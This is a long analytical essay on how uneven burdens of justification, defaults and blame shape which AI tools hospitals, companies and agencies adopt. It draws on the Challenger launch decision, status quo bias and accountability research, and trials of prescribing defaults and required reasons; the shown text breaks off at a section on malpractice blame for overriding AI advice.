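# Who Has to Justify What: Burdens of Justification and the Spread of Less Constrained AI Tools in Institutions

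## What a justification burden is and what makes an AI tool less constrained

Hospitals, companies and government agencies now choose among many AI tools, and their rules determine who has to justify the choice. Some choices go through unless somebody objects, while others go through only if somebody argues for them. Suppose a county benefits office has narrowed its options to two AI assistants for drafting letters to claimants. The first stops and asks the caseworker before it opens a case file, and its vendor forbids customers to use it for deciding who gets benefits. The second opens files on its own and comes with no such rule. The office manager mildly prefers the first.

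The second tool, however, comes with office software the county already pays for. It goes live on Monday unless the manager writes a two-page memo explaining why the county should wait and spend more. The manager has forty open cases and doesn't want to sign a request for delay, so the second tool goes live. In the next county, a standing rule requires the memo from anyone who wants software that opens case files without asking. The manager there, unlike the first, mildly prefers the faster tool but doesn't write the memo either, so that office also gets the tool its manager likes less, the one that asks first.

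The memo is an example of a justification burden, which is the work and personal risk of having to give reasons for a decision, before or after making it. The burden is asymmetric when one option needs reasons and its alternative needs fewer or none. In both counties, the option with the lighter burden was the default, meaning what happens if nobody makes an active choice. The personal risk can matter more than the work of writing down reasons. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), an interview study across several professions, found that people considered legal, professional and reputational liability before adopting an AI tool. One interviewee described adoption as "at your own peril" and said that judges might fear a wrong AI-assisted decision as a "political liability" if they later ran for office.

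### Who carries the burden

Those interviewees were people who might want a tool, the most familiar group to bear a justification burden. *AI innovation at the boundaries* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026) followed one such team in a Finnish public organisation for nearly a year and a half as it justified a generative AI tool for supporting decisions. People outside an institution may not have to justify the tools they use. *The New Pro Se* (2026) points out that people who represent themselves in American federal courts can start using a public chatbot immediately, while a court that wants AI to help with the resulting filings must meet procurement requirements and ethics standards.

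A burden can also fall on a reviewer who wants to refuse a tool, such as a security officer or a procurement lawyer. If the purchase goes ahead by default, the reviewer has to show what is wrong with the tool. Discrimination law illustrates how heavy such a burden can be. Under Title VII, the US job discrimination statute, a plaintiff who challenges an employer's screening method has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that, read literally, this requires a plaintiff challenging an AI model to train a rival model that performs as well and discriminates less, usually with less money and expertise than the company and little knowledge of the original.

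A user who departs from a tool's advice overrides it, and a hospital can make overrides easy or hard. A nurse may need only one click to accept a software warning but have to type a reason to dismiss it. Some users have trouble declining to use a tool at all. The AAUP, an association of American university professors, reports that faculty and staff lack meaningful ways to opt out of AI-based tools and other educational technology.

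Finally, the burden can fall on the vendor. A company that wants to limit what customers do with its model may have to defend each limit to a buyer with a large budget. An any-lawful-use clause in the contract settles the dispute in the buyer's favour by letting the buyer use the system for any legal purpose, whatever the vendor's rules say.

Adoption slows when the person who wants a tool has to do the paperwork and speeds up when the reviewer does. The amount of paperwork in an institution therefore predicts very little about adoption unless we also know who has to write it and what happens if they don't.

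### The Challenger launch decision

In one well-documented case, the burden of justification fell on the people who wanted to stop a space shuttle launch. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger the next morning. The rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints stiffened in the cold. On the coldest earlier flight, with O-rings at about 53°F, hot gas had got past the first seal, and the forecast for the launch was below 30°F. Officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, attacked the engineers' reasoning, and someone on the call pointed out that a launch at 75°F had leaked too. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, was pressed to quantify the danger and could not. After half an hour of private discussion, four Thiokol managers overruled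 their engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering and one of the four, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the company had always had to show Marshall it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the company could not. Boisjoly described the same reversal.

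In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan agreed that the burden of proof had moved and gave an undramatic reason: "It shifted because the contractor position shifted." *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998) quotes this line in order to attack it. Thiokol normally argued for launching, so it normally had to prove the rocket safe. When it argued against launching, it had to prove the rocket unsafe. On this account, nobody at Marshall need have intended the reversal. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project there, testified that he probed the basis of any contractor's recommendation, and the same questioning would shift the burden once a contractor changed sides.

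Who carried the burden mattered because so much was unknown. Dunar and Waring, in *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of the Marshall center, report that all four earlier flights below 63°F had O-ring trouble in the joints at issue, compared with three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above. Nobody presented that comparison during the call. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, answer a similar complaint from the design scholar Edward Tufte by saying that the engineers did not know all the launch temperatures, though they had tried to get them. Whoever was at fault, the gap in the data hurt the side that carried the burden. Because that side was Thiokol, the gap favoured launching, but it would have kept the shuttle on the ground if Marshall had carried the burden instead.

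Participants disagree about whether the burden of proof shifted. Mulloy denied that Marshall had asked Thiokol to prove the seals would fail; its managers said they needed hard data to overturn a rationale that had stood since the second shuttle flight. Robison and colleagues note that Vaughan's book quotes the Thiokol program manager Brian Russell comparing the call to a flight readiness review, NASA's ordinary check before launch. In Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026), Russell calls it "impossible to prove that it's unsafe". Both remarks can be true, since a meeting can keep its usual format while the standard of proof reverses, but the second comes after four decades of public retelling. A comment from Marshall's side probably deserves more weight. Its resident manager at the launch site told a Thiokol counterpart he was surprised that the roles had reversed, since Marshall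 was usually the more conservative of the two.

Allinson disputes Vaughan's reason. Allinson argues that the burden always rests on whoever wants to change the status quo, which here was a shuttle standing on its pad, and that no engineer could ever prove a flight 100 percent unsafe. Allinson adds that calling the launch a "mistake", as Vaughan does, excuses managers who had a choice. The two claims about the burden are compatible, because Allinson's is about where it should lie and Vaughan's is about where it did. They disagree about what counts as doing nothing, which is also ambiguous for offices buying AI. It may mean going without AI, or accepting whatever the vendor switches on next under the current software contract.

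Vaughan found the same pattern after NASA lost a second shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes engineers who wanted images of Columbia in orbit to see whether a piece of foam had damaged it. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" but not how to do so, although only the images could have helped them establish one. A chapter of the report concludes that both times engineers had to prove danger, where they would usually have had to prove safety. Vaughan's curriculum vitae lists her as the chapter's author, so it does not independently confirm her earlier finding.

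The reversal is also a small part of the explanation. Vaughan's *System Effects* traces both accidents to three causes that worked together: engineers and managers had come to treat repeated damage as normal, budgets and schedules favoured flying, and the layers of the organisation hid the seriousness of the problem from the people meant to oversee it. Mulloy had formally waived a launch restriction on the boosters six times in a row, without the officials above him knowing. By the night of the telephone call, the case for launching had been building for several years. Challenger therefore shows what a reversed burden looks like from inside, but it can't show that one is enough to tip a decision.

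### Five kinds of limit

A less constrained AI tool is one with fewer limits than an available alternative. The comparison only makes sense for a specific limit, because a tool can be less restricted than the alternative in one respect and more restricted in another.

A guardrail is a technical limit built into or around a model. Refusals are guardrails that come from the model's training, as when a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent. A filter that blocks certain outputs is another kind of guardrail. A usage policy is a set of contractual rules on what the vendor's customers may use the AI for, such as the ban on deciding benefits claims in the county's first product. The model may still be able to do what the policy forbids. Permission checks halt a tool until a person approves the next step, as when a coding assistant asks before deleting files. Users can often switch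 these checks off.

Institutional controls are rules set by the employer or the school. Berkeley's law school, according to The EDU Ledger's *What AI Policies Reveal About How Institutions Allocate Human Capacity*, forbids students to use AI to outline, draft, revise or translate work they submit for credit, and lets them use it only to find possible legal sources. The same chatbot is free of that limit outside the school. The last kind of constraint is prior testing. New York City's Local Law 144, which *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* cites, requires annual bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions. A tool that has not been audited is less constrained in this sense, even if it behaves exactly like one that passed.

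An AI tool with fewer limits is not necessarily less safe. A nurse on a poison-control line who asks what dose of a common painkiller is lethal needs the answer quickly, and a refusal puts the patient at risk. Limits can also come from outside the tool. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) found such organisations using AI mainly for routine and analytical work while people kept oversight of consequential tasks. A model that rarely refuses may do less harm there than a cautious model whose output nobody reads. The law also sets limits, since an employer who discriminates with the help of an unrestricted model still breaks Title VII. Tight limits can even reduce safety if they drive staff to shadow AI, which is AI used for work without the employer's approval and outside the employer's controls.

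All of this depends on the substitute limit working in practice. A supervisor who has to approve four hundred letters a day does not effectively limit the tool, and an institution that drops a permission check because "a human reviews everything" is claiming that the reviewer has enough time to do so.

### What would answer the question

The question is whether unequal burdens of justification lead hospitals, companies and government agencies to adopt AI tools with fewer limits than they would choose if every option needed the same justification. No institution makes the same choice under both conditions, so the evidence can only approximate this comparison.

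The most direct support would come from an experiment in which the staff and the two tools stay the same, the memo requirement moves from one tool to the other, and more people end up with the less constrained tool. Outside the laboratory, support could come from an agency that changed its rule on who must give reasons and then bought different tools, while prices and quality stayed the same. Records of reviewers who had doubts but let a tool through because objecting was too burdensome would also help, but they would not show what the institution would have done if the reviewers had objected.

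Evidence would count against the claim if it showed that institutions choose the same tool even when the memo is required for a different option, or that they give full reasons for the less constrained tool and want it because it does the job better. The burdens may also mostly favour tighter tools, or none, as the interviewees who spoke of peril suggest, because people have to answer for adopting AI but not for carrying on without it. The result could also split, with official purchasing growing more cautious while employees turn to whatever needs no memo. That would count against the claim as a description of what institutions buy, but support it as a description of what their staff use.

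## Theory: why uneven burdens could change which tool is adopted

Some simple arithmetic shows when a two-page memo could change the tool a county office adopts. Suppose that whoever makes the choice, the decider, picks the tool with the highest value of

b − j − s·h

where b is the tool's benefit, j is what it costs the decider to justify the tool, h is the expected harm, and s is the share of that harm for which the decider takes the blame. The institution bears all the harm, so it wants the tool with the highest b − h. The numbers below are inventions, and only the comparisons between them matter.

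Tool A, the assistant that asks before it opens a case file, has a benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 10. Tool B lacks that permission check, so it gets through more letters but makes more harmful mistakes, with a benefit of 110 and an expected harm of 40. Subtracting harm from benefit, the institution prefers A, by 90 to 70. The decider, however, takes only a fifth of the blame for harm (s = 0.2). If neither tool needs justifying, the decider prefers B, by 102 to 98, because the decider gets all of B's extra benefit but is blamed for only a fifth of its extra harm. The decider prefers A once the burden of justifying B exceeds that of justifying A by more than 4.

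A third tool, C, is a public chatbot that a caseworker uses on a personal phone without approval. Its benefit is 100 and its harm is 60, since claimants' details leave the office. A leak would be hard to trace to the caseworker, so s is only 0.05, and nobody asks for a memo about a tool they don't know is in use. C is therefore worth 97 to the caseworker. Suppose that the burden of justifying B is 10 and the burden of justifying A is 5, and that the caseworker is both the decider and the person who would have to write the memo.

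| Tool | Worth to the institution | Worth to the user before any memo | Cost of the memo | Worth to the user after the memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, asks before opening files | 90 | 98 | 5 | 93 |
| B, opens files on its own | 70 | 102 | 10 | 92 |
| C, unapproved chatbot | 40 | 97 | 0 | 97 |

The user chooses C, the worst of the three for the institution. The heavier memo on B had its intended effect, since B now ranks below A. The lighter memo on A caused the switch to C, because A falls below C once justifying it lowers its value to the user by more than 1. If the office required no justification for A and kept the memo on B, the user would choose A, by 98 to 97. Better tracing would also prevent the switch. If the user took a fifth of the blame for C, as for the other tools, C would be worth only 88.

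In this example the decider prefers B even when the burdens are equal, because the decider takes so little of the blame. An uneven burden can change the choice of a decider who takes half the blame (s = 0.5). With equal burdens, that decider prefers A, by 95 to 90, as the institution does. Requiring a memo only for A tips the choice to B if the memo lowers A's value to the decider by more than 5, as happened in the first county office. With these two tools and equal burdens, the decider agrees with the institution whenever s is above one third. A memo required for A can switch that decider to B, and a memo required for B can switch a decider who takes less blame to A. In both cases the memo changes the choice only if the decider already valued the two tools almost equally.

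### Staying put and finding a reason

How hard it is to justify a tool depends partly on whether it is already in place. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) asked 486 students to make choices such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students read that they had inherited money to invest in one of several ways, while others read that much of it was already in one of those investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Students tended to favour an option more when it was presented as the existing arrangement. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated from the answers that a choice that would otherwise split evenly would go 59 to 41 in favour of the existing option. The bias was weaker where people had strong preferences. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication with American online participants, found strong support for the effect in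 three of four scenarios.

Harvard employees showed a similar pattern when choosing health insurance, a decision with real consequences. About 10 percent of the employees who first enrolled in 1986 chose the long-established Blue Cross Blue Shield plan, compared with 31 percent of those who had enrolled earlier. Only 3.6 percent of all enrollees switched plans the following year.

The students in the questionnaire study did not have to defend their answers, so people can stick with a default even when nobody will ask them for reasons. Samuelson and Zeckhauser list several possible causes, including the cost of switching, the effort of studying the alternatives, and a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. People also feel more regret when harm follows action than when it follows inaction. Only some of these influences belong in j. Reputation does, since a manager who reverses an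 earlier decision may appear to admit that it was a poor one. Status quo bias would make an office cautious if it has no AI or its current tool asks permission first, but lax if the vendor has already switched on the tool that doesn't ask.

People who expect to defend a choice may also favour the option with the best argument behind it, even if they would privately have picked another. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 marketing students to choose among products. Some students learned that a booklet would list their choices by name and that classmates might ask them to explain, while others were promised confidentiality. One choice was between a cheap beer and a more expensive beer of higher quality. Simonson sometimes added a decoy, a third beer that was plainly worse than one of the two, such as one that cost more than the expensive beer and was no better. A decoy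 tends to draw people towards the option that beats it, which researchers call the attraction effect.

Among students who expected to explain themselves (the named group), 87 percent chose the more expensive beer when the decoy favoured it, and 53 percent chose it when the decoy favoured the cheaper beer. In the confidential group, the figures were 67 and 57 percent. Simonson's explanation is that an option's superiority to the decoy is a fact, so it can justify the choice whatever the evaluator's tastes. Even the named group felt only mild pressure to justify their choices, rating their chance of having to do so at 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.2 in the confidential group.

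Another of Simonson's studies is relevant to the difference between j and s. A separate group of 100 students rated how hard each choice would be to justify and how likely it was to attract criticism. They expected middle-of-the-range options to attract less criticism but not to be any easier to justify. A manager might therefore buy a middle-of-the-range AI tool to avoid criticism, even without a better argument for it.

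Simonson's work predicts an advantage for whichever tool is easier to justify, whether that tool is cautious or lax. In an AI purchase, that may often be the less constrained tool, because a buyer can cite letters per hour in a memo more easily than a data leak that hasn't happened. A written rule that names the danger would give the cautious buyer something to cite. These effects may also be weaker outside the laboratory. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, knew of only five studies reporting the attraction effect with options that were not highly stylised, and pointed out that television shoppers look at the pictures on the screens instead of comparing pairs of numbers. Procurement officers who score products on a spreadsheet do compare numbers, so they may be closer to Simonson's students than to those shoppers.

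### Answering for the decision

The model treats h as a number the decider knows, but having to answer for a decision can change how carefully people estimate the harm. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe accountability in terms of who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Citing earlier work, including a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, they report that accountability has made people take evidence against their own view more seriously, but has also made them put more resources into failing projects and avoid risk indiscriminately.

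The effect of having to justify a choice depends on the audience and the timing. Tetlock told Julie Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (2017), that people think more self-critically when they are under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done and expect to answer to someone they respect whose views they don't know. Tetlock thinks most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. People who know what their audience wants tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves to a position concentrate on justifying it.

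Writing a memo before the purchase, for a reviewer whose preference is unknown, might therefore make the county manager think harder about what could go wrong. If the memo is due a month after the tool goes live, the manager is more likely to use it to defend the tool. Even the early memo may become a defence if everyone knows that the director wants AI quickly. *Do the Right Thing* offers some support for this from outside the student laboratory. In a simulated meeting, employees of several advertising agencies who felt accountable sometimes emphasised what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

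The clearest reason to expect caution comes from an experiment on medicines in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994). Participants judged whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They were especially unwilling to accept risk when they felt accountable and the drug was not yet on sale. If such a drug posed a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would have saved many more lives than it took. An AI tool that nobody has bought yet is like the new drug. A tool that the vendor has already switched on is closer to a drug on the market, so people may tolerate risks from it that they would have refused to introduce.

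Procedures can also protect the people who follow them. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report the argument that judging people on their process reassures them that they are safe if they use defensible procedures. This reassurance may help them think clearly, but process accountability can also decay into ritual, with employees following the accepted steps and citing them when the result is bad. Patil and colleagues doubt that the benefits found in the laboratory carry over to organisations, because participants in most experiments don't know which procedures their evaluators favour and have to think for themselves, whereas employees usually know which procedures will be accepted.

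When justification becomes a ritual, requiring it can make the less constrained tool, B, more attractive. Suppose filling in the form for B reduces the tool's value to the decider by 3, but a completed form halves the decider's share of the blame, from 0.2 to 0.1. B is then worth 110 − 3 − 4 = 103 to the decider, compared with 102 without the form.

### Avoiding the blame

Political scientists have paid more attention to s, the share of harm that comes back to the decider. Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Public managers may face a similar imbalance. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reports a study by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen in which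 performance data made elected officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when it suggested poor performance.

If the decider who takes a fifth of the blame also gets credit for only half of each tool's benefit, A is worth 50 − 2 = 48 to that decider and B is worth 55 − 8 = 47. The decider now prefers A, as the institution does. A decider who is blamed for harm but gets little credit for benefits can be expected to be cautious, and to prefer using no AI at all if the imbalance is severe enough.

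That prediction assumes the blame stays with the decision-maker. Weaver's list of blame-avoidance strategies includes passing the buck and jumping on the bandwagon, and in *The Blame Game* Hood traces blame avoidance in how organisations are built and how they present themselves. An official could let a committee choose the AI tool, rely on the vendor's assurances, or buy what every other agency has bought. Tetlock and Mellers mention similar herding among mutual fund managers, who reason that nobody can fire all of them. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish such anticipatory moves from reactive ones, which officials make once they face blame.

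Each anticipatory move lowers s, the decider's share of the blame. The decider who took half the blame preferred A by 5, but if a committee reduces that share to a fifth, they prefer B by 4, even though the memos haven't changed. Blame avoidance should therefore make deciders lax where responsibility is easy to share and cautious where it isn't. Hood argues that blame is not all bad because it can help establish who is responsible, which in the model means raising s.

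### Rival explanations

Less constrained tools could also spread without uneven burdens, simply because they are more capable, cheaper or quicker to get. If B's benefit were 150 instead of 110, the institution would prefer B, by 110 to 90, and moving the memo would correct nothing. Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that someone who has bought a computer system has good reason to buy compatible ones later, since replacing everything may be too expensive. An office whose AI tool comes with software it already owns saves money and work in the same way. Speed is harder to classify, because a delay may come from engineers connecting the tool to the case files, which is ordinary setup work, or from a committee reading the manager's reasons, which is part of the justification burden.

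Burdens may instead mostly hold back AI of every kind. Suppose the office can carry on without AI, which is worth 85 to everyone, does no added harm and needs no memo. If having to justify either A or B takes 20 off its value to the decider, who takes a fifth of the blame, then A is worth 78 to the decider and B is worth 82. The office therefore goes without AI, although A would have been worth 90 to the institution. The interviewees who worried about liability before adopting any AI tool fit this account, as do the accountable participants in the drug experiment.

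People may also keep the default out of inertia, in which case they would keep it even if changing it required no explanation.

To tell these accounts apart, we can compare three changes to an arrangement in which B is the default and A needs a memo. The first two alter only the memos, while the third drops the memo for A and also makes A the default. The table shows what each account predicts if it describes the main influence on the choice.

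| Main influence | The memo moves from A to B, which stays the default | A and B both need an equally long extra memo | Nobody needs a memo, and A becomes the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven justification burdens | Some users move from B to A | The balance between A and B stays the same, though some users may turn to C | Users pick the tool they prefer, whatever the default |
| B is more capable, cheaper or quicker | Most stay with B | Most stay with B | Most go back to B |
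| Burdens hold back all AI | Some users of B give up AI | Use of both falls | Total use of AI rises |
| Inertia | Most stay with B | Most stay with B | Most use A |

More than one of these accounts can be true in the same office. Burdens should matter more the closer the approved tools are in performance. Unapproved use is harder to interpret, because a caseworker may open a public chatbot either to avoid a memo or because the chatbot writes better letters. Dropping the memo for A would help to separate the two motives, since only the people who were avoiding the memo should come back to A.

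## Experiments on defaults, required reasons and blame

Researchers have run an experiment similar to the memo experiment, with doctors instead of benefits managers. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, influenza and acute bronchitis, which the drugs rarely help. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tried to discourage this among 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They randomly assigned each practice to use one or more of three interventions, or none, for 18 months.

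One of the three was accountable justification, which requires people to write a reason, visible to colleagues, before they take a discouraged action. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, the electronic health record prompted them for a reason. Their response went into the patient's record as an "antibiotic justification note". If they typed nothing, the record showed "no justification given". If they cancelled the order, they didn't need a note, so only prescribing carried a burden of justification.

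Neither of the other two interventions involved asking clinicians for reasons. "Suggested alternatives" was an on-screen list of other treatments, and "peer comparison" was a monthly email comparing a clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the lowest prescribers.

Prescribing fell in every group, including the practices with no intervention, whose clinicians had received the same education about the guidelines as everyone else. Over the 18 months, it fell by 7 percentage points more with accountable justification than without it, and by about 5 points more with peer comparison. The effect of suggested alternatives could not be distinguished from chance. The contrast between accountable justification and suggested alternatives suggests that having to give a visible reason matters more than being interrupted by a message, but the evidence is weak because the groups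 ended with similar prescribing rates.

The follow-up is more informative. *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, describes the year after the researchers ended all the interventions. They tracked 7,489 visits for illnesses that didn't call for antibiotics.

| Group | Inappropriate prescribing when the interventions ended | A year later | Still significantly below the control group? |
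|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention (control) | 14.2% | 11.8% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | No |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | No |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | Yes |

The gap between the accountable justification group and the control group shrank from about 8 points to less than 2. Many clinicians seem to have gone back to their old habits once the box disappeared. That would be expected if the box had made prescribing more trouble, but not if writing reasons had persuaded them that they were prescribing too much. The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts stopped, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves. An office that wants a memo rule to influence which AI tools its staff use should therefore expect to keep the rule in place.

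An earlier, smaller trial of the same three interventions gives reason for caution about the original result. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the prescribing rate for illnesses that didn't call for antibiotics fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent in a year, but none of the interventions had a significant effect on it. With so few inappropriate prescriptions left, a pilot of about 3,000 visits a year had little chance of detecting an effect. The drop may also mean that clinicians prescribe differently when they know someone is tracking their prescriptions.

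### A box that nobody has to tick

The University of Pennsylvania Health System got its doctors to prescribe more generic drugs without asking them for reasons. Generic drugs contain the same active ingredient as the brand-name version and usually cost less. *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016) describes two attempts. In the first, internal medicine doctors who searched for a brand-name drug saw only its generic equivalents and had to click another tab to see the brands. Generic prescribing rose by 5.4 percentage points.

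In November 2014 the health system took a different approach, adding a checkbox labelled "dispense as written" to the prescription screen in every specialty. Unless the doctor ticked the box, the prescription went out for the generic drug, if there was one. Penn Medicine reports that the generic share of prescriptions for ten common conditions rose from 75 percent to more than 98 percent.

Overriding either default took about one click, so the size of the burden can't explain why the second worked so much better. Habit may explain it, because doctors used to prescribing the brand could click through to it under the first design, while under the second, picking the brand out of habit still produced a generic prescription. The two changes also covered different groups of doctors, and the second was evaluated by a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so something else could have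 caused some of the increase. But the rise was immediate, so any other cause would have to have begun at the same time as the checkbox.

Synthroid, a thyroid medicine whose generic version is known to differ in its hormone levels, was an exception. Doctors ticked the box for 22 percent of its prescriptions. Doing so took the same click as for any other drug, but some doctors had a clinical reason to make it. Strong preferences weakened the effect of the existing option, as they did among Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students.

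### Why following a default needs no argument

Somebody argued for generics when the health system redesigned the screen, and doctors who leave the box unticked rely on that argument without having to repeat it. Only a doctor who ticks the box has visibly made a decision that a colleague might ask them to defend.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a statistical summary of earlier experiments, gives three reasons why people may stick with a default. They may take it as a recommendation from whoever set it (endorsement), treat it as the existing state of affairs and feel that leaving it means giving something up (endowment), or find it less work (ease). Defaults had larger effects in experiments whose design triggered endorsement or endowment.

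Endorsement does the most to remove the need for an argument, because people who follow a default can say that whoever set it presumably thought about it. They can be wrong about this. Employees who find an AI assistant already switched on in their office software may assume that their employer examined and approved it, when the vendor chose the setting and nobody at the employer reviewed it. The vendor and the employer can then each rely on a judgment that the other never made.

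### Having to explain why the software is wrong

A trial in Tennessee combined a default with a required reason, and software generated the recommendation. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, studied 15 cancer clinics and 562 patients with advanced disease. Guidelines favour giving such patients early palliative care, which is aimed at symptoms and quality of life, but few get it. Normally the oncologist has to notice that a patient needs it, explain it and place the order.

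The researchers reversed this at seven clinics chosen at random. Each week an algorithm scored patients using rules adapted from national guidelines, and a staff member checked the records of those it selected. The oncologist then received a message that explained why the patient qualified and asked for a reason if the oncologist opted out. If the oncologist did not opt out within 48 hours, a nurse telephoned the patient and offered an appointment. At the other eight clinics, oncologists referred patients as usual.

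Within 12 weeks, 43.9 percent of patients at the seven clinics had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8.3 percent at the other eight. Clinicians opted out for only 31 of 296 patients. Their most common reason was that the patient wasn't ill enough.

Parikh and colleagues introduced the required reason together with the default and the nurse, who took over most of the work of making a referral, so nobody can tell from this trial how many more clinicians would have opted out if a single click had been enough. The referral stood for 265 patients. Some of their clinicians probably agreed with it, while others may not have opened the message in time. The patients' own answers give a rough sense of how much disagreement there might have been, although patients and oncologists have different reasons for refusing. When the nurse telephoned to offer an appointment, 37 percent of the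 patients declined, and they only had to say no.

The results for patients were mixed. Among those who died during the study, 6.5 percent at the seven clinics received chemotherapy or similar treatment in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1 percent at the other clinics, but these percentages come from only 20 patients. Quality of life did not improve measurably, though about half the patients in the survey didn't complete the follow-up. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that the arrangement changed what clinicians did than that it helped patients. This matters for AI tools because the same arrangement would presumably get clinicians to agree with a worse algorithm too, at least until they noticed. In Tennessee, a person removed the algorithm's mistaken scores before any oncologist saw them.

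### The dispute over how large these effects are

People mostly hear about the successful trials, so the average effect is more informative. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, from experiments that compared an opt-out default with an opt-in one. On average, the groups differed by about two thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.68), the usual measure of how much individuals vary. When the choice was yes or no, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points.

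The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten were not significant in either direction, and two were significantly negative, meaning that people chose the option less often when it was the default. Almost all of this variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Defaults worked better in consumer choices than in environmental ones. An institution that changes a default can reasonably expect some movement towards it, but cannot safely assume a shift of 27 points.

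Adding inconvenience may work about as well as setting a default. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reported an average effect of d = 0.67 for making an option less convenient and d = 0.58 for defaults. The estimate for inconvenience comes from only five results, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.19.

All of these averages would be too high if researchers published only the trials that worked. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias and found, if anything, the opposite. Their correction added eight missing studies with large effects, which raised the average to 0.80. They also warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary as much as theirs did.

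The sharpest challenge concerns the larger body of work on nudges, which change how a choice is presented while leaving every option open and hardly altering prices. Nudges include defaults, reminders and simpler letters. Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 nudge studies and found an average effect of 0.43. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* calls their analysis the most comprehensive of its kind. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many unsuccessful studies are missing, and the average fell to 0.04.

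Maier and colleagues' title overstates their results, at least for defaults. For nudges that provide information, they found strong evidence that the average effect was nil. For nudges that change the structure of the choice, which include defaults, the corrected average was 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and the data fitted an effect and no effect about equally well. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average for this category rose to 0.23 and the odds were about three to one in favour of an effect. Results also varied a lot within nearly every category, so some nudges could work well even if the average one did nothing. The title of Szaszi, Higney and colleagues' (2022) paper, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, is more defensible.

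Another way around the problem is to study a complete set of trials. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to scale*, obtained the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that test such interventions for government agencies. In 126 trials involving 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a similar sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

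This comparison can't support a case against defaults, though people sometimes cite it for that. DellaVigna and Linos excluded default changes from their main analysis, and they had only one such trial because the nudge units could rarely change a default. They add that defaults tend to have larger effects than the letters and emails the units mostly tested. The comparison is a better guide to what happens when an agency emails its staff to recommend the safer of two AI tools, where an effect of one or two percentage points seems about right.

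Even that may be a slight overestimate. In *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) found what they call suggestive evidence that results in which a nudge backfired were missing from the government trials too. A team can still choose which outcomes to emphasise when the list of trials is complete, and 28 of the 32 advance plans that Maier and colleagues examined gave no sample size.

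The dispute matters less for the medical trials, because Meeker and colleagues and Parikh and colleagues each compared randomly chosen groups in working clinics. Correcting the average of several hundred other studies doesn't change the 36-point difference in Tennessee. But the dispute affects how far anyone should generalise from trials that became well known because they succeeded.

### Blame for disagreeing with AI

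For a doctor who departs from software advice, having to defend the decision in court after a patient is harmed may be a larger burden than taking a minute to type a reason. Several experiments have measured this legal risk by describing a malpractice case to members of the public and asking for a verdict.

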